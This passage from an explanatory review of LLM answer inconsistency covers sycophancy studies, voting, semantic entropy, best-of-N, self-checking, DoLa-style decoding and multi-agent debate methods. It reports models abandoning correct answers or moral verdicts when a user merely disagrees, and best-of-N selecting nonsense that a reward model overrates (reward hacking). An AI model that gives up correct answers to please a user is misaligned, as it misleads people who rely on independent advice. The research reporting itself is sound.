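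*Study: Generative AI Succumbs to Conversational Misinformed Pressure and Argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes tests of seven models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, warned that a critical decision could then depend on when someone asked.

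Four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably. The models also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-70B, all old by late 2026, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

More recent models still change correct answers. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) tested whether a bad argument could make a model do this without any social pressure. The researchers showed each model an argument it had earlier written for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question it had answered correctly, then asked the question again. With reasoning switched off, the seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%,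 and 30.4% when the prompt also revealed that the argument was its own.

A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replayed each exchange with and without the objection and measured the difference. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly without visible reasoning. On 240 short moral scenarios, a fairly confident contrary opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often. The increase was 91.7 points in the scenarios where at least 4 of its 21 earlier answers had favoured the minority verdict, but there were only ten of these. Where all 21 had agreed, the increase was still 17.5 points.

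A model is sometimes right to change its answer. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 15% of its replies when nobody objected. Under four of the six politely worded objections, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of the replies with a calculation reached the correct conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom recalculated, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Counting changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from the cases where Haiku gave in. Debate has the same problem, because a model may change its answer either to correct an error or to conform.

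### Contradictions between related answers

A model can also contradict itself across questions whose answers logically depend on each other. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) measures this with 350 families of five questions. One family states that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. The basic question asks whether the ground is wet. One variant asks whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet, and another replaces the if-then statement with its equivalent contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining.

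GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly, but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. If it had answered every variant as accurately as the basic question, with independent errors, it would have got all five right in about 94.6% of families (0.989⁵). Contrapositives and double negatives caused most of the errors, while changing a sentence from active to passive caused few. The larger GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on the basic questions and got all five right in 86.6% of families.

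More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's figure to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's unchanged. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negatives but fell from 92% to 20% on those about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" families, it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. A measure that counted only false statements would have missed these unnecessary abstentions.

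Adding "not" to a question can make a model contradict itself. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model might answer "Madrid" to both versions. When the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

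Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four open-weight models and found that "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that favour an alternative of the same type, such as Paris instead of Madrid. If the original answer has a large lead, the weakening may be too small to overcome it. That would explain why the models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. People rarely ask questions like "What isn't the capital of Spain?", but the repeated answers are another case of a model failing to use a fact it has.

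### Three kinds of error

Because the three birthdays differ, we know that at least two are false without looking up the real one. More generally, if a question has only one right answer, a model can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer. A model that gives its most common date in six runs out of ten is right in at most 60% of them.

Disagreement does not show which answer is right, or whether any of them is. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK", so a majority vote could only have chosen a wrong number. The birthday answers had no majority. Resampling would have exposed the problem in both cases, but the sensible next step was to abstain, or to check a record or count the letters.

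Other errors stay the same each time a model answers a question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated, in the same or different words, in all 15 of its random samples. They compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

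Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, as an error detector. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when the model repeated the same wrong answer, where 0.5 is chance. A second model was more useful, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

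Llama was not necessarily right on the other 90.4%, since it may have made different mistakes or the same one less regularly. The figure also comes from one pair of older models, and evidence on correlated errors in other pairs is less encouraging. Still, a disagreement between two models is a reason to check the answer, even if each model is perfectly consistent.

If most models make the same error, adding another model is unlikely to help. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in training text may cause some repeated errors, and models from different companies could easily learn the same misconception. When they do, only outside evidence, such as a reliable document, a measurement or a calculator's output, can reveal the mistake.

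| Kind of error | Resampling the same model | Asking a second model | Checking outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies between samples | Reveals it | Often reveals it | Reveals it |
| Stable in one model, different in another | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Shared by most models | Misses it | Usually misses it | Reveals it |

The boundaries between these kinds depend on how many answers are sampled and how the question is worded. Huang and Zhang point out that after 21 identical answers, a different answer could still have a probability of up to 13%, because 21 samples would miss an answer that likely about 5% of the time (0.87²¹). Rewording the question may also expose an error that resampling with the original wording did not.

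The distinction matters for debate because copies of one model are likely to share a stable error and agree on it from the start. Debate can also turn a useful disagreement into agreement on a wrong answer. In *From Self-Check to Consensus*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2025) argue that debate and self-review often favour consistency over accuracy.

### When answers may differ

Some questions have many good answers. A model asked ten times to suggest a name for a café or summarise a report may give ten different answers, all of them good. Faghih and colleagues make the same exception for creative writing and summaries. A summary can still contain a faithfulness error, but a difference in emphasis or wording is not evidence of one.

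Questions of opinion need similar care. Huang and Zhang did not treat any verdict on their moral scenarios as the true one, so a changed verdict is not a factual error, but the reason for the change can still matter. In one scenario, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 samples, then switched to "wrong" after the user merely stated the opposite opinion. Someone who wants independent advice would have reason to object to that switch, whichever verdict they prefer.

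Two factual answers can also differ without conflicting. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct for Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of the city, but an exact text comparison would count them as a disagreement. A question such as "How long is the flight?" may get different answers because it leaves out the destination, and the remedy is to ask for it. Measuring inconsistency therefore requires first deciding which answers count as the same and whether the question has a single right answer.

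## Sampling, checking and decoding methods to try before debate

Debate uses several times as much compute as a single answer, so simpler methods are worth trying first. Some involve sampling several answers, then voting, measuring disagreement or picking the one that scores best. Others involve prompting the model to check its work or changing how it picks each token.

### Voting on repeated answers

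Once someone has decided which answers count as the same, the simplest remedy for inconsistency is a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, which prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several answers at a temperature above zero, and selects the most common final answer, whatever reasoning led to it. Self-consistency needs no training or second model, and it needs only the model's text output. N samples cost about N times as much as one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, 64 answers of 1,000 tokens to a 500-token question cost $2.82, compared with 4.4 cents for one.

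Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 70% of the time, a majority vote over five samples is right 83.7% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 31.7% of the time. With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but whose errors are spread over so many answers that the right one is still the most common.

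The early gains were large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Newer models have fewer errors to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that 20 samples improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, while using about 20 times as many tokens. On the mathematics test MATH-500, 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 98% to 99.6%. That removes four-fifths of the errors, but the test has only 500 problems, so the drop is at most from ten errors to two.

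Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly with more than 15 samples. Loo attributes this to stray wrong answers. However, the study used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model's mistakes could also explain the fall. Wang and colleagues describe a similar variant, universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all the samples and selects the one most consistent with the rest. This is useful for free text, where no two answers match exactly.

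Voting can reduce accuracy on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The vote was less likely than a single sample to be right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of samples and the same wrong answer in 50%, a vote over many samples will almost never be right.

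Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on some questions outweighed the losses on others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* is therefore wrong, at least for individual questions, to describe accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples. The percentages would differ for a stronger model, but voting lowers any model's accuracy on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

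Agreement among the first few samples does not identify those questions reliably. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer if at least six of the first eight samples agreed, and otherwise voting over 64 samples. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64, and the number of samples fell by 37% for Qwen and 29% for Llama. Even on the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's 28.6%.

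### Measuring disagreement

A vote always returns an answer, even when the samples are split. Semantic entropy uses the same samples to decide whether to trust an answer at all. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to catch confabulations, their name for wrong answers that are arbitrary. The software samples several answers, and a language model tests each pair for whether each answer implies the other. If both do, the answers go into the same group. Where group k contains a share pₖ of the answers, the entropy is

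H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose ten answers to "When did the bridge open?" fall into three groups, with five giving 1931, three giving 1932 and two giving 1937. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and ten different answers give 2.30. A user can set a threshold using questions with known answers and have the system abstain or search for evidence when the entropy exceeds it.

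Semantic entropy can be computed from text alone. Ten answers form 45 pairs and so require up to 90 tests of implication, but a small model can run these with little compute. The tests can group answers wrongly. "Queens, New York" implies "New York City" but not the reverse, so a test that requires implication in both directions would treat Feynman's two correct birthplaces as a disagreement. Semantic entropy also doesn't improve the answer itself, so it reduces hallucinations only if the system does something different when the entropy is high.

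*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence, which is read from the model's token probabilities and takes less compute because it needs only one answer. Bahuguna's measurements suggest one reason. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave that sample's answer letter a probability more than 700 million times that of the next option. The written reasoning has already settled the letter by the time the model produces it, so the letter's probability reveals little about whether the reasoning was sound.

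### Picking the highest-scoring answer

Best-of-N also samples N answers, but keeps the one that scores highest with a reward model, a separate model trained to estimate the quality of answers. It requires generating N answers and scoring each one. It needs access to the reward model, but only text from the model that answers. Unlike a vote, it can pick a right answer that appears only once.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-N as a form of inference-time alignment and proved a limit on how much quality it can lose compared with an ideal choice. With true quality measured from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound is

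loss ≲ C/N + ε√N

- C measures how rarely the model produces the ideal answer. If there is only one ideal answer and the model gives it 20% of the time, C is 1/0.2 = 5.
- ε is the typical size of the reward model's error on answers the model normally gives.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates. With C = 5 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.56 for 10 samples, 0.24 for 63 and 0.64 for 1,000. The omitted factors would change these numbers, but the bound would still fall and then rise.

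A reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about rare answers. Suppose one answer in 500 is nonsense that gets the top score. Five samples include such an answer 1% of the time, but 1,000 samples include one 86% of the time, and best-of-N then selects it, which researchers call reward hacking. Huang, Block and colleagues also proved that in some cases the loss grows with √N, so a better proof could not remove the second term in general.

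Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Its accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. To lower the scores of unusual answers, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers, then subtracted from each score a penalty proportional to the network's prediction error, which is large for answers unlike those it has seen. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples.

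The penalty helps when unusual answers are bad, but it also lowers the score of a rare correct answer when the usual one is wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues instead proposed accepting answers at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be accepted, rather than always taking the top one. They proved that this method's guaranteed quality does not fall as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a related method, soft best-of-n, which lets the user choose a point between ordinary sampling and always taking the top-scoring answer. Someone who uses plain best-of-N can get much of the protection by testing several values of N on questions with known answers and choosing the one with the highest accuracy.

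### Asking a model to check its own answer

In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers them separately and then revises the draft. If a draft says that a chemist won a prize in 1986, one of the questions might be "Who won the prize in 1986?" The method needs only the model's text output. If each question gets its own call, checking five facts takes about eight calls: one for the draft, one to write the questions, five to answer them and one for the revision.

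Self-checking may help somewhat, because Hu and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong scientist even though they answered separate questions about both scientists correctly. But if the model has learned a false date, it will probably give the same date when asked about it separately. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* treats self-checking as one of several safeguards that reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

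Asking a model more loosely to review its whole answer lowered accuracy in early tests. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise their answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

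GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.5% on GSM8K without review and between 88% and 91% after one review, depending on which of three prompts asked for it. The smallest drop was one question in 200, which could easily be chance. All these models are from 2023, before developers widely trained models to reason at length, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current model reviews its work.

Huang, Chen and colleagues found that some of the gains earlier studies reported from self-correction came from using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is an unrealistic advantage. With it, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Part of the CommonSenseQA gain may come from elimination, because a model retrying a multiple-choice question has one fewer wrong option to choose.

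Another gain from self-correction came from a weak first prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated a published self-correction method on a writing task with fixed requirements, and it raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the score was 81.8 without any revision, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. Anyone testing self-review or debate should therefore first move any useful instructions from the later prompts into the first one.

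The later tests by the University of Arizona and by Huang and Zhang suggest that models can often repair an error that someone else points out, but some also give up right answers when a user merely disagrees. An objection helps if it is reliable or if it leads the model to do the work again. Reliable objections are easy to get for code. Wang and colleagues describe Self-Debug, which runs the model's program and gives the model the result, so a failed run exposes an error even if the model had judged the program correct.

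### Changing how the model picks tokens

Unlike sampling and checking, decoding methods change the model's token probabilities, with the aim of making it more likely to state facts it has learned but would not otherwise produce.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compare the model's final layer with an earlier one. They had noticed that when Llama models produce a name or a date, the prediction often keeps changing until the last few layers, whereas for words such as "the" it settles much earlier. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two layers. For each token it picks the earlier layer M, from a preset range, whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer N. If q_N(x) and q_M(x) are the two layers' probabilities for token x, its new score is

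F(x) = log( q_N(x) / q_M(x) ) if q_N(x) is at least 10% of the highest final probability, and −∞ otherwise

The software converts these scores to probabilities in the usual way. Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with Washington State, whose capital is Olympia although Seattle is more famous. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Next token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Final ÷ earlier | Probability under DoLa |
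|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 40% | 45% | 1.125 | 10% |
| Olympia | 3% | 30% | 10 | 90% |
| Purple | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 | 0% |

Ordinary decoding would favour Seattle, but DoLa chooses Olympia because Olympia's probability rises tenfold between the layers while Seattle's hardly changes. "Purple" has the highest ratio, but DoLa excludes it because its final probability is below the cutoff of 4.5%, which is 10% of Seattle's. Without the cutoff, DoLa could produce nonsense by choosing words whose tiny probabilities happen to differ between layers.

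The method needs the internal states of several layers, so it works only on models whose weights the user can run. It adds little time, but it can choose the wrong token. If Seattle's probability had risen from 3% to 45% and Olympia's had stayed near 30%, DoLa would have strengthened the error. And if the earlier layer gives every token about the same probability, dividing by those probabilities leaves the ranking unchanged.

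On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa cut the share of questions answered falsely from 69.6% to 57.9% for the smallest Llama model, which has 7 billion weights, but raised it from 37.5% to 43.6% for the 33-billion-weight model. The larger model declined 38.1% of the questions under ordinary decoding but only 8.2% with DoLa, and TruthfulQA counts declining as truthful. Its score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. As with the tests of newer models, whether the larger model's results are an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does.

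Inference-time intervention, also from 2023, changes the model's internal states. Researchers collect the states for true and false statements, find a direction that separates the two, and push the states in that direction while the model writes. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled statements, but hardly any extra computation. In Chuang and colleagues' comparison on the 7-billion-weight Llama, the intervention gave false answers to 50.9% of TruthfulQA questions, fewer than DoLa, but raised the score on a multiple-choice version of the test only from 25.6% to 25.9%, while DoLa reached 32.2%. The intervention had used TruthfulQA examples to find its direction, so these results do not show how well it works on other subjects. It also pushes every answer in the same general direction, whereas the repairs that worked in Ruscio and Thompson's experiments pushed towards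 one particular right answer, which the researchers had to know in advance.

Other methods contrast different models instead of layers. An early version favoured tokens that a large model rated much more highly than a small one did. Later versions replaced the small model with an "evil" one trained to hallucinate, but Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that training on particular kinds of error produces only a narrow range of hallucinations to steer away from. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Language Models through Multi-Model Contrastive Decoding* (NeurIPS 2025) adds a model trained to be truthful. It combines the token scores of the base, evil and truthful models, checks for hallucinations as each token appears, and can go back to revise. It outperformed earlier methods on several tests, but it requires training two extra models and running all three for every token.

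Some of the reported gains from contrastive decoding may not reflect less hallucination. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) studied models that answer questions about images, using POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They found that much of the improvement came from crudely shifting the model's answers towards "yes" or "no". For instance, if a model answers "yes" too often, any push towards "no" can raise its score, even if it doesn't use the picture any better.

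*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, finding that the size of the contrast carried no information about whether the model was hallucinating. Neither study tested text-only models, so they do not refute DoLa. But they show why a decoding method should outperform both greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and a meaningless shift of the same kind.

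### Making two judgements from one model agree

A language model can generate an answer or judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and the two results often conflict. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats this conflict as a game between a generator, which proposes answers, and a discriminator, which judges them. The method adjusts both sets of scores until they approximately agree, then uses them to rank the candidate answers. With this method, LLaMA-7B outperformed the much larger LLaMA-65B on several tests.

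Bayesian strategic decoding, which *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) describes in an earlier version of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, develops the same idea. The generator and a verifier each start with a score for every candidate answer. At each step, each moves its scores towards the other's while keeping them close to its own previous scores. The process stops when both rank the candidates in the same order with similar scores. A further check marks candidates as unreliable if their place in the ranking changes when clarity counts as well as correctness.

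The players don't exchange arguments or write new answers, so the process takes far less computation than a debate over the same candidates. It needs a fixed list of candidates and the model's probabilities for them. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 78.1 for LLaMA-13B, against 76.6 for PaLM-540B, a model about 40 times as large, and a 12.4% improvement for DeepSeek-7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

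Zhang and colleagues argue that debate often makes answers more consistent but less accurate, and their own method only partly avoids this problem. They prove that the basic game with n candidates has n! possible equilibria, one for each ranking the two players could agree on. With three candidates there are six, two of which put the worst answer first. The equilibrium the game reaches depends on the players' starting scores, which may contain the same error if they come from the same model.

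### When the model is consistently wrong

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. The methods then do the following:

| Method | Access | Work per question | Result for a repeated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Text | N answers | The wrong answer wins unanimously |
| Semantic entropy | Text | N answers, then grouping | The entropy is 0, as for a reliable right answer |
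| Best-of-N | Text and a reward model | N answers and N scores | There is nothing better to choose |
| Chain-of-verification | Text | About k + 3 calls for k checks | Helps if a separate question brings out the right fact |
| DoLa | Internal states of several layers | Slightly more than one answer | Helps if the right token is above the cutoff and rises more than its rivals |
| Inference-time intervention | Internal states and labelled examples | About one answer | May change the answer, for better or worse |
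| Multi-model contrast | Token scores from three models | Three models for each token | Helps if the truthful model favours the right answer |
| Bayesian strategic decoding | Probabilities for listed candidates | Two sets of scores | Helps if the right answer is listed and the verifier favours it |

Drawing more samples is a poor solution when the model rarely produces the right answer. If that answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, finding it takes about 10,000 samples on average, and a vote would still discard it. A reward model could select it, but only by scoring it above all the others. Decoding methods can change a repeated answer without more samples because they alter the output probabilities, but they use no evidence from outside the models to determine which changes are corrections.

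Other ways of detecting errors also do worse on errors that a model repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues tested three besides semantic entropy, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On these errors, token probabilities scored 0.46 to 0.63, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75. A probe, a small classifier they trained to recognise errors from the model's internal state, did best, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 when its training and test questions came from the same set.

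Adding a probe of a second model's internal state as that model processed the answer raised those scores to between 0.81 and 0.93. Even a smaller second model could help. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on science questions, a Llama model with 3 billion weights raised the score from 0.83 to 0.85, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. These probes require labelled examples and access to both models' internals, and can still miss a misconception that both models share.

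## How to run a debate between models

Unlike a vote, a debate lets each model instance use the reasoning in the other answers to revise its own.

### The basic procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that later versions modify:

1. Send the question to each debater separately. Ask for an answer with reasons, in a format that lets software find the final answer.
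2. Give each debater a new prompt that contains the other debaters' full answers and repeats the question.
3. Ask each debater to use those answers as extra information and to write an updated answer in the same format.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the planned number of rounds, using the latest answers each time.
5. Take the most common final answer.

For a mathematics problem, the first prompt asked the model to solve it, explain its reasoning and put the final number in a box. The second presented the other debaters' solutions as additional information and asked for an answer again, without telling the model to look for mistakes or defend its position. For a biography, the second prompt asked the model to examine its own draft and the others closely, then write an updated version.

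The original experiments mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. The table shows scores as percentages, with a dash where Du and colleagues did not test a vote.

| Task | One answer | Self-review | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
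| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by only four problems out of 100, which could be chance. The vote also used three answers, while the debate generated six. Debate's lead of almost 13 points in arithmetic is harder to dismiss.

In the main test of factuality, the debaters wrote short biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists, and ChatGPT compared each one with a list of facts from Wikipedia. The score is the share of listed facts that the biography got right, excluding those ChatGPT marked as uncertain. An invented detail does not lower the score if the list has nothing on that subject, so the rise from 66.0 to 73.8 does not show how many hallucinations debate removed.

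A false detail can spread from one debater to another. In one published debate, two debaters wrote biographies of Stephen Bourne, the author of the Bourne shell, a Unix program. In the first round, one of them also credited him with bash, a later program that Brian Fox wrote. In the second round, both biographies contained the error.

### One question, three debaters

A GSM8K question from the same experiments can show both a useful and a harmful change. Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says this overstates the true number by 20%. If Kelly is right, how many attended? The true number x satisfies 1.2x = 48, so the answer is 40. An easy mistake is to take 20% off 48, which gives 38.4. The three debaters' answers below are invented.

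| Debater | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, from 1.2x = 48 | 38, after copying B's subtraction and rounding | Harmful |
| B | 38.4, from 48 − 9.6 | 40, after finding that 1.2 × 38.4 is only 46.08 | Useful |
| C | 40, from 48 ÷ 1.2 | 40 | None |

The vote gives 40 after both rounds. Two debaters changed their answers, but one change corrected an error and the other introduced one, so the number of right answers stayed at two. Debate increases that number only when corrections outnumber new errors. If C had followed A, the result of the second vote would have been wrong.

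Both kinds of change occurred in real debates between two copies of GPT-3.5. On the concert question, the debater that began with 40 objected to its peer's answer, then wrote out the peer's calculation as its own, and both finished on 38. On another question, about laundry from 80 hotel rooms, one debater correctly counted 15 items per room and got 1,200. The other counted nine and got 720, but switched to 1,200 after reading the first debater's solution.

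The debater with the right laundry answer misdiagnosed its peer's mistake. It treated the peer's count of nine as correct and attributed the error to the multiplication, although 80 × 9 is 720. The peer changed its answer before seeing this comment, so the correct derivation was enough without any criticism.

Debate can also produce an answer that no debater gave at first, which a vote cannot do. In one problem, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download, spends 20 minutes installing updates and has to start the download over. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT reached the correct total of 160 minutes: 40 for the lost download, 20 for the updates and 100 for the full download.

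### Counting the tokens

Suppose a question has 100 tokens and each answer has 300. Three debaters write 900 tokens in each round, or 1,800 over two rounds. In the first round they read only the question, 300 tokens in all. In the second, each reads the question and all three first-round answers, including its own, or 1,000 tokens per debater and 3,000 in total. Over both rounds the debaters read 3,300 tokens, not counting the instructions.

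For n debaters, R rounds, a question of q tokens and answers of a tokens, the totals are

tokens written = nRa

tokens read = nRq + n²(R − 1)a

The n² appears because each of the n debaters reads n answers. Adding debaters therefore increases the reading much faster than the writing.

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent samples | 1,800 | 600 |
| Three debaters, two rounds | 1,800 | 3,300 |
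| Three debaters, four rounds | 3,600 | 9,300 |
| Eight debaters, two rounds | 4,800 | 20,800 |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the debate with three debaters and two rounds costs 9.8 cents and the six samples cost 7.7 cents. The formula applies when each prompt contains only the latest answers. If the software keeps every earlier round in the prompt, the four-round debate uses 17,400 input tokens instead of 9,300. Debate is also slower because each round has to wait for the one before, while independent samples can run at the same time.

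### Forcing a disagreement

The basic procedure can do little if every debater starts with the same wrong answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary debates between three copies of GPT-3.5 and found that more than half of the final errors came from questions on which all three first answers were identical and wrong. Their paper, *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, addresses this by making model instances argue for answers they would not have chosen.

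An earlier remedy was to put debaters on opposite sides. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) used this to counter "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reviews its own work. One debater answers the question. A second is told that it disagrees and is asked for its reasons and its own answer. A judge then either accepts an answer or lets the debate continue, for up to three rounds. If it has accepted none by then, it extracts an answer from the whole exchange.

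Liang and colleagues tested debate on 200 questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3. Her average speed seems to be 2, but she spends three times as long going up, so it is 1.5. Debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, compared with 29.5% for self-consistency and 27.5% for self-review. Debate generated 2.46 times as many tokens as a single step-by-step answer. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate, so using a stronger model helped more than adding debate.

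These questions suit the method because their obvious answers are usually wrong, so a debater that must object to them is usually right to object. On GSM8K, whose questions are not designed to mislead, debate improved accuracy less, from 70.2% with a single step-by-step answer to 73.8%.

The method of Fang and colleagues, CFMAD, assigns the answers before anyone argues. With two candidate answers, it works as follows:

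1. For each candidate, an instance of the model explains why that answer is correct, whether or not it is.
2. A critic tries to persuade the instance that its answer is wrong.
3. The instance defends its answer.
4. A judge reads both exchanges and chooses.

This takes seven model calls, or ten if it first samples three answers to find a candidate. On 300 questions from CommonsenseQA, CFMAD scored 79.3%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary debate and 77.3% for a vote over seven samples. The lead over the vote is only six questions, but CFMAD also scored highest on the other three datasets. The criticism seems to improve accuracy, which fell to 75.0% on CommonsenseQA when the judge received only the initial explanations.

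False answers are somewhat harder to defend than true ones. On a fact-checking task, model instances assigned the false verdict abandoned it about 10 percentage points more often than those assigned the true one. Many defenders of true verdicts also abandoned them, despite instructions to hold their position.

CFMAD can pick the right answer only if it is one of the candidates. On true-or-false questions, two candidates cover every possibility. For multiple-choice questions, Fang and colleagues used the most common of three sampled answers and one other option drawn at random as candidates. CommonsenseQA has five options, so when the most common answer is wrong, the random one is also wrong three times out of four, and the judge has to choose between two wrong answers.

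A further problem is that defending a false answer can fill the debate with invented arguments. Gupta, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CSMAD*, avoid this by giving two instances different statements to evaluate, without telling either what to conclude. The method checks whether an existing claim is true, so a longer text has to be split into claims first. Suppose the claim is that chairs with cotton seats are durable:

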